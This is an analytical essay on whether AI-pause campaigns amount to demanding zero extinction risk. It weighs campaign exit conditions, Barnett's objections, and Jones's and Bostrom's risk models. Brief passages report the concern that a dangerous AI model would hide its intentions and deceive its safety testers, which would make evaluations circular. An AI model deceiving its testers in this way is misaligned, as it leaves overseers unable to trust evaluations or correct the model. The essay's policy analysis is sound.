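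A YouGov survey for Yahoo News in October 2025 asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63% said the same about AI becoming too advanced for people to control. Campaigners can fairly cite this as evidence of widespread fear, but it doesn't measure what risk people would accept. People may find the risk intolerable even if they think extinction is unlikely, and those who think it likely may not have considered what risk would be low enough.

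In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This doesn't show that they have accepted the risk of extinction, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses its help and leaves that risk almost unchanged.

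## Do the demands amount to zero tolerance in practice?

Joseph Miller would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction for each new model. But if developers could never meet the condition for ending a pause, the pause would in practice be a permanent ban, regardless of what he or PauseAI intended.

### A condition that nobody can meet

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this objection in 2023, in an online debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, so the debate was in large part about longer pauses and when to lift them. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI for more than ten years.

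His main reason was that safety is hard to prove. Many people who fear AI expect a dangerous system to hide its intentions, even under close examination. Barnett thought that if the law required companies to "prove" safety in a strict sense, they would not manage it in six months, and he doubted they could in decades, or perhaps even centuries.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks AI companies are taking unacceptable risks, agrees about the difficulty. His 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that today's safety tests are largely circular because they work only if the model is not deceiving its testers, which is one of the things the testers need to find out.

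Barnett also expected hardware overhang to make a pause harder to end the longer it lasted. Officials who foresaw a sudden jump in AI's abilities might extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump bigger.

PauseAI would pause the relevant hardware improvements too, but Barnett doubted that governments could hold back progress for long. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban raised it by 1,000%, about a decade of progress would cancel the increase. Improvements in training methods are harder to stop because small groups can make them. He concluded that enforcing a pause for more than a few decades might require a worldwide police state. He would prefer even that to an imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

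The historical record partly supports him. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy was meant to last three months and became part of a permanent phase-out. But scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining genes from different organisms (recombinant DNA), after agreeing on rules for containing the experiments and without proving that every experiment was safe.

A permanent pause would amount to zero tolerance only if it also blocked a system whose actual risk was one in a billion, and the same is true of PauseAI's "never" clause. A strict demand for proof would block such a system.

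### Is a published exit condition enough?

Supporters of a pause can reply that it will not become permanent if governments say in advance what would end it. A commenter under *Is pausing AI possible?* argues that any case for a pause should state its "resume" conditions, but doubts that people agree on what counts as acceptable AI behaviour. One of Barnett's critics suggests lifting the restrictions piece by piece, with experts approving particular kinds of AI as they become safe.

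In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that he would let developers go further once they could do so with "negligible catastrophic risk". This condition is strict, but it does not require zero risk. He thought meeting it might take decades. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

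The campaigns' own conditions are less helpful to an official who has to apply them.

| Text | What would end the restriction? | Who decides? | What evidence is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Several wordings, such as mitigated risks | An Executive Council | Not stated |
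| Sanders and Casar's temporary pause | A working agency with rules and a review process | The US government | Officials have finished the work |
| Stop AI's proposal | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| ControlAI's British bill | Nothing, unless Parliament changes the law | Parliament | Not stated |

Only the American pause has a condition for ending that anyone could easily check, and that condition does not require AI to become safe. The other conditions could lead to a reasonable licensing system or a permanent ban, depending on who interprets them.

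PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gave more detail in an article with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about existential risks. They would let development continue once regulators were "convinced" that a model would not risk a takeover or an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and regulators can be convinced of this without being certain.

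But before anyone could risk such an explosion, Barten and Meindertsma would require researchers to have "decisively solved" alignment, found a way to combine humanity's conflicting values, and limited unforeseen side effects. In the same article, they write that it is impossible to foresee the side effects of carrying out humanity's current values, and they doubt that any organisation could control a godlike AI. If they are right, developers could probably never meet all the requirements. The article therefore supports Barnett's objection better than PauseAI's official proposal does.

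### How much risk is growth worth?

Campaigners could accept that a pause might last forever and still prefer it to a serious risk of extinction. Whether they should depends partly on what people would lose. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economist's study of this choice, begins with a model in which AI makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate *g* but has a yearly probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI as long as:

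*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption, so *v* is about 6. The left side of the formula is the expected loss from running the AI for another year, and the right side is the gain.

Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the usual American rate. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side is 12%, so society should stop immediately. If the yearly risk is 1%, the left side is 6%, so society should continue until people are rich enough, and life is pleasant enough, for *v* to reach 10.

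How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so society would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, and society would stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% risk. When *γ* is 3, it would accept only 2%.

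Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
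| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little extra extinction risk, but longer lives justify much more risk because added years of life are the same kind of good as the lives at stake.

The model does produce zero tolerance in one special case. If society gives the distant future as much weight as the present, and AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero because an endless future is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future nearly full weight raises the acceptable risk above 90%, since all future generations would benefit from longer lives. Concern for future generations therefore does not by itself justify zero tolerance.

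Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks for illustration and does not claim to settle whether to shut AI down. His models also assume that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would disagree, because only extinction would end humanity's future.

The acceptable risks in the table also don't justify building AI today. Jones points out that waiting may be best while safety research can still reduce the danger. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) added the option to pause to the model. With corrected code published in 2025, some pause was best under certain assumptions.

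### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts more emphasis on the harm of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die too unless medicine improves enormously.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to treatments that gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy if:

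(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Any risk below about 97% passes this test. If the treatments added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching immediately with never launching. In Bostrom's model, waiting is better as long as safety research saves more expected life than is lost to deaths in the meantime. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, his formula implies launching once the risk is down to about 19%. If research halves the risk every year, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 3.4%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait is about nine years in the first case and four in the second. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much safer another year would make AI, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single fixed threshold.

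In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects researchers to learn most about safety when they can study the finished system. PauseAI would stop developers before training, when Bostrom thinks each year of waiting achieves less.

He shares Barnett's fear that a moratorium could harden into a "de facto permaban". If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them.

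The 97% figure counts only people alive now. In a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this restriction is morally correct. In 2003, when he counted future generations, he concluded that a delay of more than ten million years might be worthwhile if it reduced the risk to humanity's future by one percentage point.

One reader objected that Bostrom's simple test would also approve of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years (3% of 1,400), slightly more than the 40 expected otherwise. Most people would find that trade monstrous, so maximising average life expectancy is a poor guide to what is morally acceptable.

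### Does any campaign put survival above everything else?

Jones and Bostrom weigh survival against other good things, whereas zero tolerance gives survival absolute priority. Under zero tolerance, no cure could justify a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, however many lives it saved. Even Bostrom's argument that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years is less strict. By the same ratio, avoiding a one-in-a-billion risk would justify a delay of about one year.

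Someone who cared only about humanity's survival might still accept some risk from AI, because AI could reduce other dangers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. For illustration, suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which a safe superintelligence would end, and research reduces the risk from AI by a twentieth each year. Once the risk from AI is down to 2%, another year of research removes 0.1 percentage points, while the other dangers add about as much. After that, each year of research removes less, so waiting longer would make extinction more likely.

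None of the campaigns defends absolute priority for survival as a principle in its main documents. PauseAI says the risks must be balanced against the costs of pausing. Stop AI's demand for "absolute safety" has the same effect as absolute priority, but the group does not argue that a tiny risk should outweigh every possible benefit.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US came closer to zero tolerance in an online discussion. She criticised attempts to "balance the benefits and the risks", and said that the best option for now was to "slam the brakes" and "worry about benefits after". The word "after" puts survival first in time without making the benefits worthless. She also wrote that the ideal solution was for everyone to pause and then agree on standards for safe development.

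### No second chance

Campaigners' best reason for treating AI differently from other technologies is that extinction cannot be undone. Barten and Meindertsma point out that this rules out trial and error. A society that waits too long can usually still build the technology, but it may not survive building it too soon.

This is a good argument for waiting while research is making AI safer. Bostrom puts deaths worldwide at about 62 million a year. Even if a superintelligence could prevent all of them from its first day, a year's delay would lead to no more expected deaths than a 0.8% risk of killing everyone alive today. A year's delay would therefore be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%, but reducing the risk from one in a million to zero would save an expected 8,000 people, while the delay could lead to millions of deaths.

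Counting future generations would make the second delay look better. But deaths during a pause are also irreversible, and if Barnett and Bostrom are right, the pause could be hard to undo. Irreversibility justifies a much lower threshold than people accept for ordinary accidents, but it does not show that the threshold should be zero.

It is also the usual reason for putting the burden of proof on developers. They create the danger and know most about their systems, so they should have to wait if the evidence is unclear. But deciding who must provide the evidence does not settle how much they need. Häggström wants developers to demonstrate convincingly that a model's risk is "small" before they release it. He accepts that nobody can reduce risk to zero, and would not object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that a model ended civilisation. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen,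 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "the only safety possible is relative".

Barnett prefers a presumption in favour of innovation, and wants strong evidence before governments create a global system to suppress AI. Yet he is sympathetic to requiring licences for deploying powerful systems, which would also make developers get approval first. He and the campaigners disagree more about how much evidence of safety to demand, and what to do until it is available, than about who should provide it.

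### Does everyone have to agree?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. He points out that the driver asks the passengers, while AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people they may be endangering.

Taken strictly, this objection would forbid even tiny risks, because a single refusal would be enough to stop a project. Häggström estimates that crossing a street has a greater than 1 in 10³⁰ chance of setting off events that end in a global catastrophe. People cross streets without asking for everyone's consent, so a workable rule has to ignore very small risks or let some people decide for others.

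In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström calls universal consent "tantamount to a blanket prohibition". He asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, which is a demanding condition but not zero tolerance.

A majority vote to accept the risk would still expose the people who voted against it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore speaks of collective consent, which is closer to how democracies approve a power station than to how a patient agrees to an operation.

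Someone dying of cancer could also object that she never agreed to a pause that delayed a cure. Campaigners can answer that exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to save them from an existing one. Many people accept that distinction, and it supports asking the public before building superintelligence. The distinction is less convincing when the risk is one in a billion, since people impose larger risks on one another whenever they drive.

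### Should campaigners name a number?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction he would accept his "Faust parameter". He puts it at 2% for AI development as a whole, because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. When a campaigner names a figure like this, developers know how low they have to get the risk, and critics know that the campaigner would accept AI development if they got it that low.

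A limit on extinction risk can mislead unless it specifies whether it applies to one model, one year or the whole of AI development. If companies accepted a 2% risk for each new model, and each model carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic complained in 2023 that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy position. He preferred *responsible scaling policies*, which let companies build more powerful models only if they pass certain tests. A commenter on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) replied that pressure for concrete demands could produce "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". This is a serious problem for a numerical limit, because if regulators cannot tell a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, a one-in-a-million limit will look more exact than it is.

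A campaign does not need to give an exact figure to show that it would accept some risk. Häggström refuses to state his own Faust parameter, but he rules out zero tolerance by placing it within an enormous range, far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below today's risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

Naming a limit could also weaken a campaign's bargaining position. If PauseAI said it would accept a one-in-a-million risk, companies might offer one in a thousand and ask to meet in the middle. Elmore has argued that campaigners should ask for everything they want "without pre-surrendering". That could explain why an opening demand leaves out a number, but if governments wrote "guaranteed" into a treaty, regulators would have to apply it.

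### What do the critics quote?

Critics who accuse campaigners of demanding zero risk rarely quote a campaign that does so. Barnett puts "prove" in quotation marks but does not name anyone who demands proof. The one call for a halt he quotes is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium, which specifies how long and where the halt should apply, not how much risk is acceptable.

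Dean Ball objected to the idea of "until proven safe", but the Statement on Superintelligence, which he was criticising, does not use that phrase.

The most direct accusation comes from a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. The critic says the standard case for a pause justifies any delay, "no matter how costly", if it makes humans even slightly less likely to lose control of AI. That would put survival ahead of everything else, but the critic attributes this view to effective altruists in general, not to PauseAI or Stop AI.

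Bostrom presents his opponents as objecting to near-certain doom or to a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation, both far above zero. Another forum critic made the opposite of the zero-tolerance complaint, arguing that PauseAI's case makes sense only if extinction is extremely likely. The campaigns' own wording, especially PauseAI's "guaranteed" and Stop AI's "absolute safety", would be better evidence of zero tolerance.
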